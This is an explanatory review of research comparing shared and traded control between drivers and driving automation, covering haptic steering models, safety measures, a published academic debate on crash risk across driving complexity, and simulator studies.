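# Shared control between driver and automation: its effect on crash risk in simple and complex driving

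## What shared control is and how its safety is measured

In shared control, a driver and an automated system steer a car, or set its speed, at the same time. A common example is a motor that pushes gently on the steering wheel when the car drifts towards a lane marking, while the driver remains free to go along with the push or steer against it. The main alternative is traded control, in which the driver and the automation take turns. A driver who switches on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a chosen distance to the car ahead, hands over the pedals and takes them back by braking. Both arrangements exist because the automation in most cars on the road can handle only some situations, which leaves part of the work to a person. Researchers disagree about which arrangement leads to fewer crashes, and one proposal is that the answer depends on how complex the driving environment is.

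### Sharing and trading

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) distinguished shared from traded control in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of ways for an operator and a computer to run a remote underwater vehicle together. In their terms, the two share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade control when they work on it at different times. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) use the same definitions in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, with the driver as the operator.

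Shared control usually means that the driver and the automation act on the same task. When a driver steers while cruise control holds the speed, they are doing separate tasks. Marcano, Díaz and colleagues (2020) note in *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles* that an earlier author counted this division as a form of shared control, but that most of the field does not.

The 1978 definition is still too broad, since it would include power steering, where motor and driver turn the wheel together. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) gives a stricter definition, in which human and robot must act together in a continuous cycle of perceiving and acting, on a task that either could carry out alone under ideal circumstances. This excludes power steering, which cannot follow a road by itself. It also excludes lane departure warnings, which beep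 but leave the steering to the driver, and decision support, which suggests an action and waits. Stability control, which brakes the car to stop a skid, is excluded because no driver could do its job unaided, even though it acts directly on the car. *Conceptualising Automated Driving Shared Control Hazard Causes* (Monkhouse, 2022) describes stability control and anti-lock brakes as making brake inputs that override the driver's own.

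Authors do not use these terms consistently. *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2020) swaps the two 1978 definitions, and de Winter and colleagues complain that even specialists use "shared control" for any imperfect automation that needs a human. The term a study uses is therefore a poor guide to the system its participants drove, and it is safer to check what the system did when the driver turned the wheel.

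### Forces on the steering wheel

Most research on sharing in cars concerns haptic shared control, in which the automation works through forces that the driver can feel on the wheel or the pedal. The steering version has a simple mechanical core. Picture the driver's arms and the automation's motor as two springs on one wheel, each pulling it towards its own target angle. A spring pulls harder the stiffer it is and the further the wheel stands from its target. If the driver's stiffness is Kd and the automation's is Ka, the driver's torque is Kd × (driver's angle − wheel angle), and the automation's torque has the same form. The wheel comes to rest where the two torques cancel:

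wheel angle = (Kd × driver's angle + Ka × automation's angle) / (Kd + Ka)

This is an average weighted by the stiffnesses. It simplifies an equation for the moving wheel in *Impedance Modulation for Negotiating Control Authority in a Haptic Shared Control Paradigm* (Izadi, Bhardwaj and Ghasemi, 2020). That equation also includes inertia, damping and the torque that the road sends back through the tyres.

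Suppose a driver wants to turn the wheel 10° to pass a parked car, while the automation's target is 0°, straight ahead. If the driver's stiffness Kd is 4 and the automation's stiffness Ka is 1, the wheel settles at (4 × 10 + 1 × 0) / 5 = 8°. The driver's arms then apply 4 × 2 = 8 units of torque, and the motor applies 1 × 8 = 8 units in the opposite direction, which the driver feels as resistance. The driver can reach 10° by aiming for 12.5°, or get closer to it by stiffening the arms. Raising Kd to 9 brings the wheel to 9°, while loosening the grip to Kd = 1 leaves it at 5°. If the driver lets go, Kd falls to zero and the wheel moves to the automation's target.

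Drivers change their share of control authority from moment to moment without pressing a button. Izadi and colleagues report that drivers do this by gripping the wheel more tightly, using two hands instead of one, changing posture, or tensing opposed muscles at once. The researchers' computer simulations varied the driver's stiffness from 0.05 to 1 newton-metre per radian. The designer sets the automation's stiffness, which Zwaan, Petermeijer and colleagues (2018) call the level of haptic authority in *Adaptive steering wheel stiffness in driving with Haptic Shared Control*. They note that designers usually keep it constant.

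Averaging the driver's and the automation's steering commands can also be worse than following either one. Izadi and colleagues simulated a driver and an automation with targets on opposite sides. With the automation's stiffness fixed, the two commands cancelled and the wheel angle stayed near zero. If the two were trying to pass an obstacle on different sides, the car would drive straight at it. Letting the automation lower its stiffness when the two disagreed reduced the conflict in simulation, but the researchers had not yet tested this with human drivers.

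Haptic shared control is valued as much for the information it gives the driver as for the force it applies. Abbink, Carlson and colleagues argue that driver and automation should each perceive directly how the other is changing its action, without waiting for the car to move. Torque on the wheel makes this possible for the driver, who feels the disagreement before the car changes course. It also fits the older guidelines that Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011) collect in *Haptic shared control*, which say that the human should interact continuously with the automation and keep final authority. How much authority the driver really keeps depends on the tuning, however, because a strong enough motor can make the driver's own target hard to reach.

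### Mixing inputs and handing over

Engineers can also share control without any force on the wheel. In input mixing, a computer blends the driver's steering command with the automation's and sends the result to the front wheels:

u = (1 − α) × driver + α × automation

Here α runs from 0, full manual control, to 1, full automation. (Marcano and colleagues use their symbol for the automation's weight, while Wang and colleagues use the same symbol for the driver's.) With α = 0.2, a driver's command of 10° and an automation command of 0° give 8°, as in the haptic example, where Ka / (Kd + Ka) is also 0.2. But here the steering wheel is at 10° while the car responds as though it were at 8°, and the driver can't feel the difference unless the designer adds some feedback. Gripping the wheel harder doesn't give the driver more control, because the computer sets α.

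Input mixing needs steer-by-wire, in which the car has no fixed mechanical link between the steering wheel and front wheels. Marcano and colleagues point out that with a mechanical link, the driver can override the automation by applying enough force, while without one, the automation can override the driver. Abbink and colleagues expect input mixing to work well where the automation is always reliable, but to cause trouble when a driver has good reason to overrule it. They add that a changing ratio between steering wheel and front wheels may force drivers to relearn how the car responds.

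A traded system does not average the driver's and the automation's inputs. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, built a simple version for a driving simulator. As soon as the driver's torque on the wheel passed 0.2 newton-metres, the automation's authority dropped to zero and the driver steered alone. Once the torque had stayed below that threshold for more than a second, the automation gradually resumed. In the parked-car example, the driver would reach the full 10° with no resistance. The drawback is that the automation then contributes nothing, even if it was right.

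Control can also pass to the driver at the press of a button, or to the automation when it predicts a collision. Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2019) compared both schemes with haptic sharing in *Who's the Boss?*. Lu and de Winter sort all such transitions by who starts them and who is in control afterwards. The driver starts a transition by switching on cruise control, which gives control to the automation, or by braking to cancel it, which returns control to the driver. The automation starts one when it asks the driver to take over or brakes by itself in an emergency.

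Sharing and trading control can be combined in a take-over. Van Dintel, Petermeijer and colleagues observe that earlier take-over studies returned control to the driver in a single abrupt step. They tested a gradual return, varying the level of haptic authority. In the formula, Ka shrinks towards zero while the driver is holding the wheel, so a short period of sharing connects two periods of trading.

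### Which products share control

In cars on sale, the distinction depends on whether the car combines the driver's steering, braking or acceleration with the system's input, or lets one replace the other.

| System | What happens when driver and system both act | Form of control |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping assistance | The wheel pushes back for a moment; the driver can follow or resist | Haptic shared, but only during the brief intervention |
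| Lane centring, hands on | The motor goes on steering while the driver adds torque, or it switches off | Haptic shared in the first case, traded in the second |
| Lane centring, hands free | The driver takes the wheel and the system gives way | Traded |
| Adaptive cruise control | Braking cancels it | Traded |
| Haptic accelerator pedal | The pedal pushes back against the foot; the driver can follow or resist | Haptic shared |
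| Automatic emergency braking | The system brakes whether or not the driver does | Traded, at the system's initiative |

Hands-on lane centring is hard to classify, because two cars with similar advertised features can differ in whether they share or trade control. De Winter and colleagues treat Volvo's Pilot Assist as haptic shared control, whereas Marcano and colleagues judge that most commercial autopilots trade control with the driver rather than share it. The classification also depends on what the driver does. Someone who takes both hands off a shared system has set Kd to zero and is supervising automation, whatever the designers intended.

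Automatic emergency braking is contested for a different reason. In the 2022 debate, Abbink wanted to leave it out of the comparison because it doesn't replace the driver in a task that either could perform. It brakes only when the time to collision has fallen below about 0.8 seconds, so nobody could use it for ordinary car following. De Winter replied that Abbink was protecting his thesis by excluding its strongest counterexample by definition. Abbink's argument is stronger for comparing steering and following systems. An emergency brake works in the background during manual, shared and traded driving, so its record is little help in choosing among them. De Winter's argument holds for emergencies, where a system that acts without the driver may well perform better than one that needs the driver's help.

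One car often combines several of these systems. When hands-on lane centring and adaptive cruise control are both active, the driver may share control of the steering with the automation while trading control of the speed. A crash involving such a car therefore cannot be classified under shared or traded control alone.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 0, the driver does all the sustained work but may get warnings or momentary help. At Level 1, the system handles either steering or speed. At Level 2, partial automation, it handles both, but the driver must watch the road continuously and remains responsible. A Level 3 system drives without supervision under set conditions but can prompt the driver to take over. The Level 3 system Mercedes-Benz presented in 2021 worked on certain motorway sections at up to 60 km/h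 and gave the driver ten seconds' notice. Level 4 cars can bring themselves to a safe stop when they reach their limits, and Level 5 cars drive themselves everywhere.

The levels describe who does which part of the driving and who has to supervise, but not how the driver's and the automation's inputs combine. For example, George and colleagues tested haptic shared control and traded control in the same simulated car, with the same automation and the same duty on the driver to supervise it. Both versions represent Level 2, even though they combine the inputs differently. Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *DEV*, argue that the levels serve legal and manufacturing purposes at best and do little to help drivers understand their responsibilities.

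### What makes driving complex

Driving complexity has no agreed unit. A road can be complex because of its layout, with sharp bends, junctions or merging lanes, or because the traffic is dense. Rain and darkness add complexity by making things harder to see, and people add it when their next move is hard to predict, such as a child at the kerb. The time available also matters, because a situation that a driver could handle in ten seconds may be impossible to handle in one.

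Halin and colleagues define environmental complexity as the proportion of a driver's mental, perceptual and physical resources needed to drive safely in a given setting. They would like to express it as an index from 0 to 1. Counting the objects in view would not be enough, because a group of pedestrians chatting on the pavement may demand less of a driver than one pedestrian walking towards a crossing. They say that how to compute the index is still an open question. Experimenters who compare "simple" and "complex" driving therefore choose their own versions of each, and a result from one pair of scenarios may not hold for another.

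The nearest equivalent for the machine is its operational design domain, the set of conditions in which its makers intend it to work. How difficult a situation is for the machine depends on its sensors and software. Abbink and colleagues give the example of adaptive cruise control, which tracks the car ahead less well in bad weather and can lose it altogether in sharp bends and roundabouts. Most drivers can easily follow another car round a roundabout. An empty motorway, by contrast, suits automation well but tires people through monotony. De Winter and colleagues reproduce test data from an automated car that followed magnets buried in the road. Poor visibility that would burden a driver would not affect such a car's lane keeping, because it does not need a view of the lane.

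Complexity for the driver and complexity for the car also change for different reasons. A software update can make a junction easier for the car without making it easier for the driver, while fatigue makes it harder only for the driver. A claim that links complexity to the best form of control could therefore mean that people need more help on hard roads, which favours more automation, or that automation makes more errors there, which favours keeping the driver involved.

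De Winter and colleagues judge complexity mainly by how hard a situation is for the automation. They call an environment simple if the automation can perceive and predict it well enough to warn the driver early that it is reaching its limits. Discussions of higher automation typically assume that drivers get 10 to 30 seconds to take back control, but in city traffic nobody knows in advance how much time there will be. Defining complexity this way can produce labels that differ greatly from everyday usage. For example, De Winter and colleagues class an imminent rear-end collision as low in complexity because the system can easily establish that a crash is coming and that hard braking is the right response. For the driver, who has less than a second to react, it is among the hardest situations in driving.

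### Measures of safety, from crashes to workload

Studies of shared and traded control rarely count real crashes. They use substitutes, and these differ in how much they reveal about crash risk.

The most direct measure of safety is the number of crashes per distance driven. Analysts compare two groups of cars by dividing one group's crash rate by the other's. If cars with the system have 3 crashes per million kilometres and similar cars without it have 4, this rate ratio is 0.75. Crashes are rare, so a useful ratio requires data from a great deal of driving, and it is difficult to find groups that are similar enough to compare. If drivers use a system mainly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per kilometre anyway, the ratio will make the system look safer than it is. Crash records also tend to include the product's name but not how its inputs combined with the driver's.

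In a simulator, researchers can compare systems cleanly by staging the same hazard for every participant and counting the collisions, but this measures only part of the risk. Crash frequency is the number of dangerous situations per kilometre multiplied by the chance that each ends in a crash. For example, a system that steers wrongly once in 50,000 km, with drivers who fail to correct one error in ten, would crash once in 500,000 km. A system that errs five times as often would crash only once in a million km if its drivers missed one error in a hundred. An experiment can estimate how often drivers miss an error, but not how often the system makes one, because the experimenter sets that rate. George and colleagues put a silent failure into every automated drive and warned participants that the automation might cause collisions, so their drivers were surely more alert than a commuter who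 has gone more than two months without an incident.

Time to collision is the time left before two vehicles would collide if their speeds didn't change, and researchers use it to identify near misses. A car 20 metres behind another and travelling 10 metres per second faster has two seconds left. Near misses are much more common than crashes, so smaller studies can find differences in them, and Halin and colleagues include them in their definition of risk. However, a low value may only mean that the driver braked late but under control. Two cars a metre apart at the same speed also have no finite time to collision, even though there is little margin if the first one brakes. Researchers therefore often report time headway as well, which is the time the following car needs to cover the gap.

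Lane position is less directly related to crashes. Researchers usually report the average distance from the lane centre or how much the car wanders. Large deviations lead to lane departures, but a few centimetres in the middle of a wide lane have no obvious bearing on crashes, and skilled drivers may cut a bend slightly on purpose. Abbink, Carlson and colleagues describe driving as managing tolerances, which vary with driver and situation. Measures of lane position also miss other risks, such as higher speed. De Winter and colleagues cite a simulator study in which haptic steering support brought drivers closer to the lane centre but also led them to drive faster.

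Every experimental measure depends on which situations the researchers include. Abbink and colleagues admit that they and others had often tested shared control only on the tasks it was designed for, which hid its limits. They call for tests beyond those limits too, because if a driver's involvement helps anywhere, it should help there.

Workload, the effort a task requires of the driver, is the weakest indicator of crash risk. Researchers measure it with questionnaires such as the NASA Task Load Index, with a second task that uses up spare attention, or through heart rate and pupil size. A change in workload can make driving safer or more dangerous, because drivers miss things both when they are overloaded and when they are bored. A system that lowers workload may therefore help in dense traffic but do harm on a quiet motorway.

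## The theory that the safer form of control depends on complexity

The proposal that traded control is safer in simple driving and shared control in harder driving came out of a classroom debate. For about ten years, de Winter and Abbink of Delft University of Technology argued opposite sides in front of their students, and Petermeijer, of the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, then looked for common ground. De Winter and colleagues published the debate in the same order in 2022. They limited it to car driving and haptic shared control, so the resulting theory does not cover input mixing. They wanted to provoke new hypotheses, and Petermeijer remarks that both debaters picked evidence to suit their case.

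### Six pitfalls of automation

Both debaters start from six known ways in which people's responses to automation reduce its benefits. Most research on these responses concerns traded control, where the driver supervises for long stretches and occasionally takes over.

- Lost awareness: the driver stops following the traffic, or loses track of which functions are on. Someone may believe that lane centring is active after it has switched off.
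- Deskilling: manual skill fades without practice. Some users of Tesla's Autopilot told interviewers that they felt uneasy when they went back to an ordinary car.
- Unbalanced workload: the driver has almost nothing to do for an hour, then has to work out what has gone wrong and steer within seconds.
- Behavioural adaptation: drivers spend the added safety on something else. In one simulator study they drove faster with adaptive cruise control than without it.
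- Misuse: drivers rely on the automation more than it deserves. Before one of the first fatal crashes of a partially automated car, the driver had reportedly ignored several alerts to hold the wheel.
- Disuse: drivers leave a helpful system off, for example because lane keeping assistance annoys them.

The evidence for the six varies in strength. Deskilling is the hardest to prove, since an experiment would need one group of drivers to give up automation for a long time while another kept using it. The best data come from outside driving. In a 1958 laboratory study, people who had learned to hold a model plane steady performed worse after one or two years without practice, but they recovered within about 15 minutes. That would be reassuring for a driver returning to manual driving for a whole trip, but not for one who has to correct a failure within seconds. Automation does not always reduce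 awareness. De Winter and his co-authors mention experiments in which motivated drivers noticed more with the automation on, probably because it freed some of their attention.

### The case for keeping the driver steering

Abbink accepts all six pitfalls but blames them on traded control, not on automation itself. The same software can be used for traded or shared control. For example, adaptive cruise control calculates how the car should speed up or slow down. Its designers can let it control the speed alone, or they can turn the calculation into a force on the accelerator pedal, which the driver feels and acts on. Abbink's laboratory built such a pedal.

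Abbink expects the pitfalls to shrink because the driver never leaves the task. A driver who feels each correction through the wheel should notice when the automation is heading the wrong way, and should learn over time how far to trust it. Constant steering keeps skills in use and evens out the workload. The driver can also correct the system without switching it off, which removes one reason to stop using it. Abbink admits that behavioural adaptation remains and that designers have to deal with it separately.

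He argues that traded control works in airliners because airlines select and train their pilots and put two in each cockpit, and pilots usually have far more time to react than drivers. His most striking evidence is a simulator study by Flemisch and colleagues (2008), in which the automation failed silently just before a bend. Drivers who had been sharing control stayed in their lane, while all those who had been supervising the automation left the road.

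Abbink says he too would choose traded control once the automation is good enough for a manufacturer to accept responsibility while it drives. He and de Winter therefore disagree only about imperfect automation whose errors the driver is still responsible for catching.

### The case for taking the driver out

De Winter answers that a system that needs the driver's input is also affected by the driver's mistakes. He takes this point from Sheridan, who noted in 1995 that operators of high-speed trains and nuclear plants have to keep their hands off the controls in critical situations because human input can be slow and unreliable. De Winter argues that in routine driving, haptic support makes people slightly better at staying in their lane or keeping their distance from the car ahead, but automation does both even better without the driver. Using results from a simulator study, he calculates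 that in emergencies, automatic steering would lead to fewer collisions than shared steering even if it failed in a quarter of cases.

He also finds several of the six pitfalls in shared control itself. When a driver follows the automation's path closely, the forces can become too weak to feel, so the driver can no longer tell from the wheel whether the system is on. Deskilling may also occur, since research on motor learning suggests that physically guiding people's movements does not help them learn and may hold them back. Neither debater cites a long-term experiment on deskilling in drivers, so both positions on it are guesses.

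Shared control adds the problem that the driver and the automation can steer against each other, for example when the automation plans to overtake and the driver wants to stay in the lane. Software that predicts what the driver intends can make this rarer, but its predictions will sometimes be wrong. De Winter cites a survey in which drivers of commercially available cars trusted lane keeping assistance less than adaptive cruise control, partly because lane keeping assistance felt uncomfortable. Drivers who switch it off are back to manual driving and gain nothing from it.

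De Winter questions how often a complete sensor failure would happen just before a bend, as it did in the experiment. Investigators examine serious automation crashes, and manufacturers can then correct the fault. This is a fair objection to the weight Abbink puts on the experiment, but it does not invalidate the result. Crash risk depends both on how often the automation fails, which is de Winter's concern, and on what happens once it has failed, which is Abbink's.

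### Hands on the wheel and mind on the road

Petermeijer objects to arguments from both De Winter and Abbink. De Winter had argued that automating driving is a moral duty because human error causes most fatal crashes. Petermeijer replies that the law makes the driver responsible for the car, so the driver is blamed almost by default as long as the car works as designed. The statistic also leaves out the crashes that drivers prevent. He answers Abbink that imperfect automation is annoying in either form. When he and others drove people close past a parked car on a test track, those with traded control took over and lost the automation's help, while those with shared control had to steer against its torque. The participants preferred shared control but found neither form pleasant.

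Petermeijer's most serious objection is to the central step in Abbink's argument, that physical engagement keeps a driver mentally engaged. He finds the idea plausible but sees little evidence for it. After months of using shared control, a driver might hold the wheel while thinking about something else.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, analysed 76 people who spent half an hour on a test track near Gothenburg in a Volvo that followed another car and seemed to drive itself. A safety driver in the back seat stood in for the automation. The researchers told participants that the system might not handle objects in the lane and that they had to step in when necessary. Thirty participants had to keep their hands on the wheel and were reminded if they let go for more than five seconds, while the other 46 could take their hands off.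 Then the car ahead suddenly changed lane and uncovered a stationary balloon car or a rubbish bag about three seconds away, and the Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning.

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and colleagues, 2018) reported that 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. The crash rate was similar whether or not drivers had to hold the wheel, and Pipkorn and colleagues found that the requirement did not make them react, steer or brake earlier. Almost all the drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed, but they rated their trust after the event, so the outcome may have influenced their ratings.

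This supports Petermeijer's doubt but does not refute Abbink. The hands-on group only had to hold the wheel while the car steered itself. In the systems Abbink describes, the forces are so small that the car keeps its lane poorly when the driver lets go, so the driver has to keep steering. This may demand more attention than holding the wheel. If so, the benefit of shared control depends on the driver still having to steer, and a strong, smooth lane-centring system could lose that benefit even though it is haptic and hands-on.

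### Three curves

Petermeijer argues that the debaters disagreed because they had different driving environments in mind. De Winter assumes environments that automation can already handle or soon will, while Abbink assumes environments in which it will keep making mistakes for years. The article ends with a graph that plots performance (accuracy and safety) against environmental complexity, with a curve for each form of control.

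The curve for manual driving is an upside-down U. People drive worse on very simple roads, where they become drowsy, and in dense city traffic, where they have too much to attend to. Traded control performs best on simple roads such as motorways, where automation outperforms people, but it gets worse quickly as the surroundings become harder to perceive and predict. Shared control performs worse than traded control on simple roads, but it holds up for longer as complexity increases and performs better than manual driving over a wide range.

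According to the theory, shared control becomes safer than traded control at moderate complexity. At higher complexity, such as in a city centre with mixed traffic, it becomes less safe than manual driving, and de Winter and colleagues conclude that the driver should then switch it off. They do not explain why this happens, but the spring formula for the steering wheel offers a possible mechanism. If the driver has a stiffness of 4 and aims for 10°, while the automation has a stiffness of 1 and pulls towards −10°, the wheel turns only (4 × 10 − 1 × 10) / 5 = 6°. An occasional wrong pull is easy to correct, but frequent ones add work when the driver has no capacity to spare.

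The graph compares steady driving in each form of control and leaves out the risk of changing between them, though the article's text acknowledges it. A trip from a motorway into a city centre would go from traded to shared to manual control. The driver could lose track of who is steering at each change, so a car that always used the safest form for the road could still be less safe than one that stayed with the second safest.

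### The time a driver has to take over

Much of the argument that traded control is safer in simple driving and shared control in complex driving depends on how much warning the driver gets. Under traded control, a driver who has stopped paying attention to the traffic needs time to look, understand and act. Early take-over experiments found that mistakes are common when the notice is short, and Petermeijer infers that they will be uncommon when it is long. On a well-mapped motorway, the automation can often predict when it will reach its limits. In a city, it may not detect that it needs help until the need is urgent, which favours shared control because the driver is already steering.

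Evidence from Gothenburg fits this reasoning. In later work at the same university, an automated car asked drivers to take over before the event that so many supervising drivers had failed to handle, and none of them crashed. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza likewise found in *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving* that earlier requests led to safer responses. These results show the value of early notice, but not whether automation on real roads will recognise a hazard early enough to give it.

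The time argument can also support traded control. Petermeijer allows this as an alternative to shared control in cities, with the driver's hands near the wheel at all times. The argument does not apply where the automation finishes the task itself, as an emergency brake does, because the driver does not have to take over.

De Winter and colleagues give no equation, but their reasoning implies a simple one. Let e be the share of demanding situations in which the automation errs. Under traded control, a crash follows when the driver misses the error. Under shared control, drivers miss fewer errors, but they also make mistakes of their own in situations that the automation would have handled:

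traded crashes = e × errors missed when supervising

shared crashes = e × errors missed when sharing + (1 − e) × drivers' own mistakes

Suppose that drivers miss 30% of errors when supervising and 10% when sharing control, and that their own mistakes cause a crash in 1 in 1,000 situations. These figures and the variations in the table are invented, but they show what moves the crossing point.

| Case | Automation errors per 10,000 situations | Traded crashes | Shared crashes |
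|---|---|---|---|
| Automation seldom errs | 20 | 6 | 12 |
| Automation errs ten times as often | 200 | 60 | 30 |
| Automation seldom errs, but short notice makes supervisors miss 90% of errors | 20 | 18 | 12 |
| Automation errs often, and drivers' own mistakes are also ten times as common | 200 | 60 | 118 |

With the original figures for drivers, shared and traded control are equally safe when the automation makes about 50 errors in 10,000 situations. Shared control can become safer if the automation makes more errors or drivers get less notice. But if complex roads increase drivers' errors as much as the automation's, traded control remains safer. The theory therefore holds only if the automation's errors, or the ones supervising drivers miss, increase faster with complexity than the mistakes drivers make while sharing control.

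### Levels of automation and the lumberjack hypothesis

De Winter and colleagues support the curves with a general model by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000). The model divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine can do more or less of the work at each stage. In this model, a high level of automation is justified when it does little harm to human performance, when it is reliable and when a wrong decision has minor consequences. Automation on a quiet motorway may meet the first two conditions, but it hardly meets the third, because a wrong swerve at motorway speed can be fatal.

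The model also fits shared control less well than De Winter and colleagues imply. They treat traded control as the higher level of automation, but a haptic system also monitors the road, analyses it, selects a steering angle and applies a force. The main difference is that in shared control the driver does all of these things too.

The related lumberjack hypothesis is named after the saying "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall". It holds that the more of a task is automated, the better performance is while the automation works and the worse it is when the automation fails, because the person has lost touch with the task. Wickens, Onnasch and others tested this by pooling 18 experiments, many from fields such as aviation and process control. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of that analysis.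 With a higher degree of automation (the "DOA" of the title), routine performance improved and workload fell, but awareness and performance after a failure got worse.

The trade-off was moderate overall. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average rank correlation between the degree of automation and performance was 0.51 in routine work and −0.34 after a failure. The trade-off was much stronger in experiments where the more automated system chose or recommended an action instead of only analysing information. A lane-centring system chooses a steering angle whether it shares control or trades it, so the pooled result is better evidence for preferring warnings to automated steering than for preferring shared to traded control. Most of the experiments used students, and the analysis recorded only whether a difference was statistically significant, not how large it was.

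The strongest challenge came from *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2019), a study in a nuclear power plant simulator. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures with different amounts of automated help. More automation was associated with better awareness, and it did no measurable harm when something failed. In an earlier reply to a critic, Jamieson and Skraaning had argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from simple laboratory tasks may not carry over.

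Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested the hypothesis. A valve in the plant failed while the automated assistant kept working, and a working assistant can be expected to help with a faulty valve. The awareness measure covered which readings were important, not their current values. With eight crews in each condition, the study may also have been too small to detect a difference, and operators' ratings of how out of touch they felt did fit the hypothesis. The objection about the valve is the strongest, because the hypothesis concerns failures of the automation itself. Even so, Wickens and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how well the hypothesis holds in complex real work.

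A larger and newer experiment gives partial support. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, had 204 students direct simulated air traffic. For half of them, the automation highlighted aircraft that might come too close to each other, and for the other half it resolved these conflicts itself. Both versions missed 6 of 30 conflicts. Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to deal with the missed conflicts but resolved about as many of them. In a car, even a much shorter delay could make a correction too late to help. However, automation that fails one time in five is a poor model of the rare failures the hypothesis is mainly about.

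Reliability is a similar concern. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a 2022 systematic review, describes an "automation conundrum" in which supervisors become less likely to notice critical information and step in effectively as automation becomes more reliable. Some evidence from drivers supports this. In the AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, a US study of partial automation, people paid less attention to driving after six weeks with the system, at least on less demanding roads, where the curves favour traded control.

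This does not invalidate the curves. If automation improves until it makes a tenth of its former errors, and supervisors then miss three times as large a share of them, crashes still fall by 70%. Better automation would increase the total risk only if the share of errors that drivers miss grew by a larger factor than the number of errors shrank. More transparent automation may also soften the trade-off. Wickens proposed it in slides for a NASA talk, so that people can see what the automation is doing while they still benefit from it. Forces on the steering wheel could show drivers what the automation is doing, provided that drivers attend to those forces.

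### How to test the theory

De Winter and colleagues call their graph hypothetical, and they based its curves on argument rather than fitting them to data. When they wrote, only a few studies had directly compared shared and traded control. They also expect the curve for traded control to move to the right as technology improves. Waymo's driverless taxis were already running in parts of some large cities in 2022, although the choice between shared and traded control doesn't apply to a car with nobody ready to take over. The point where the curves cross therefore applies only to one version of one system. Unless a study fixes that version, any result that contradicts the theory could mean only that the automation was better or worse than the theory had assumed.

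The meaning of complexity is a deeper problem. The article roughly treats a road as simple if the automation can handle it, so automation does well on simple roads almost by definition. But the curve for manual driving depends on what tires or overloads a person, and one horizontal axis cannot represent both kinds of difficulty.

To separate them, researchers would have to rate roads by how hard people find them to drive manually and vary the automation's error rate independently. Both forms should run the same control software, as de Winter and colleagues also recommend. The following results would then count for or against the theory.

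| Comparison | Result that supports the theory | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy and hard roads, with equally frequent automation errors | Traded control is safer on easy roads and shared control on hard ones | One form is safer on both, so only reliability matters |
| Long and short notice before the driver must act | The shorter the notice, the greater the advantage of sharing | Notice makes no difference to which form is safer |
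| Silent failures after weeks of use | Drivers who share control correct more of them than those who supervise | Both groups miss about the same number |
| Shared control and manual driving in dense city traffic | Manual driving is safer | Shared control still helps |
| An older and a more reliable version of the same system | The crossing point moves towards harder roads | It stays where it was or moves towards easier roads |

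Finding the crossing point on real roads also requires the automation's true error rate, which can be measured only over large amounts of ordinary driving. In such driving, drivers decide when to use the system. Drivers in the AAA Foundation study had partial automation on more than 70% of the time, but used it less when driving became more demanding. This would bias a simple comparison of crashes with and without the automation in the automation's favour.

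## Experiments in routine lane keeping and car following

Most experiments on haptic shared control test it in ordinary driving, with automation that works. *The effect of haptic support systems on driver performance* (Petermeijer, Abbink and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 70 studies of steering wheels, pedals, seats and belts that push or vibrate. Continuous guiding forces generally improved driving compared with no support. Most of the experiments were small, with 27 participants on average, and only 10 studies used real vehicles. Carmakers rarely publish their evaluations, so the survey could not include them.

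### Following a line with help from the wheel

Griffiths and Gillespie reported an early and often cited test in *Sharing Control Between Human and Automation Using Haptic Interface* (2005). Eleven people steered a simulated car with one hand along a winding two-kilometre road at a fixed 15 mph (24 km/h). They had to follow a line down the middle of the road and steer round cylinders placed on it. In half the runs, a motor pulled the wheel towards the angle that would bring the car back to the line. The motor acted like a weak spring, with a stiffness of 1.2 newton-metres per radian and a maximum torque of 0.82 newton-metres, which a driver can easily overcome. Its controller could not detect the cylinders.

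The same people drove under three conditions. In the first, they only drove. In the second, the screen stayed blank unless they pressed a key, which showed the road for one second. In the third, they also had to indicate which of three loudspeakers had played a tone.

| Condition | Reduction in path error with the motor on | Cylinders hit, motor off | Cylinders hit, motor on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving only | 30% | 0.57% | 2.8% |
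| Brief glimpses of the road | 41% | 1.8% | 6.4% |
| Driving and locating tones | 38% | 3.4% | 4.3% |

With the motor on, drivers needed to see the road 29% less often and located the tones 18 milliseconds sooner. But they also hit more cylinders. The increase was statistically significant in the first two conditions, although hits were few. In the first condition, they rose from about two to about nine in 330 passes.

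The path error covers only the stretches between cylinders, because the researchers left out the two seconds before each cylinder and the one second after it. The improvement of 30% or more therefore describes driving in which the driver and the motor were steering along the same path. At a cylinder, the driver had to steer around it while the motor pulled the car back to the line on which it stood. The faster responses to tones also disappeared there. With the motor assisting, drivers looked at the road less often, which is usually counted as a benefit because it indicates lower visual demand, but they hit more than three times as many obstacles.

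### Weak forces, strong forces and no hands

Mulder, Abbink and Boer (2012) compared manual steering, shared steering and the same shared system with the driver's hands off the wheel, on a simulated road with mild bends. In the results that de Winter and colleagues reproduce, the car strayed least from its path when driver and system steered together. With hands off, the car stayed on the road but kept its lane relatively poorly. Abbink takes this as evidence that driver and automation achieve more together than either does alone.

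However, the hands-off runs are a poor substitute for traded control. The forces were meant to guide a driver who was also steering, whereas a traded system turns the wheel with as much force as it needs. De Winter points out that, in the same data, guidance strong enough to be hard to override did better than human drivers.

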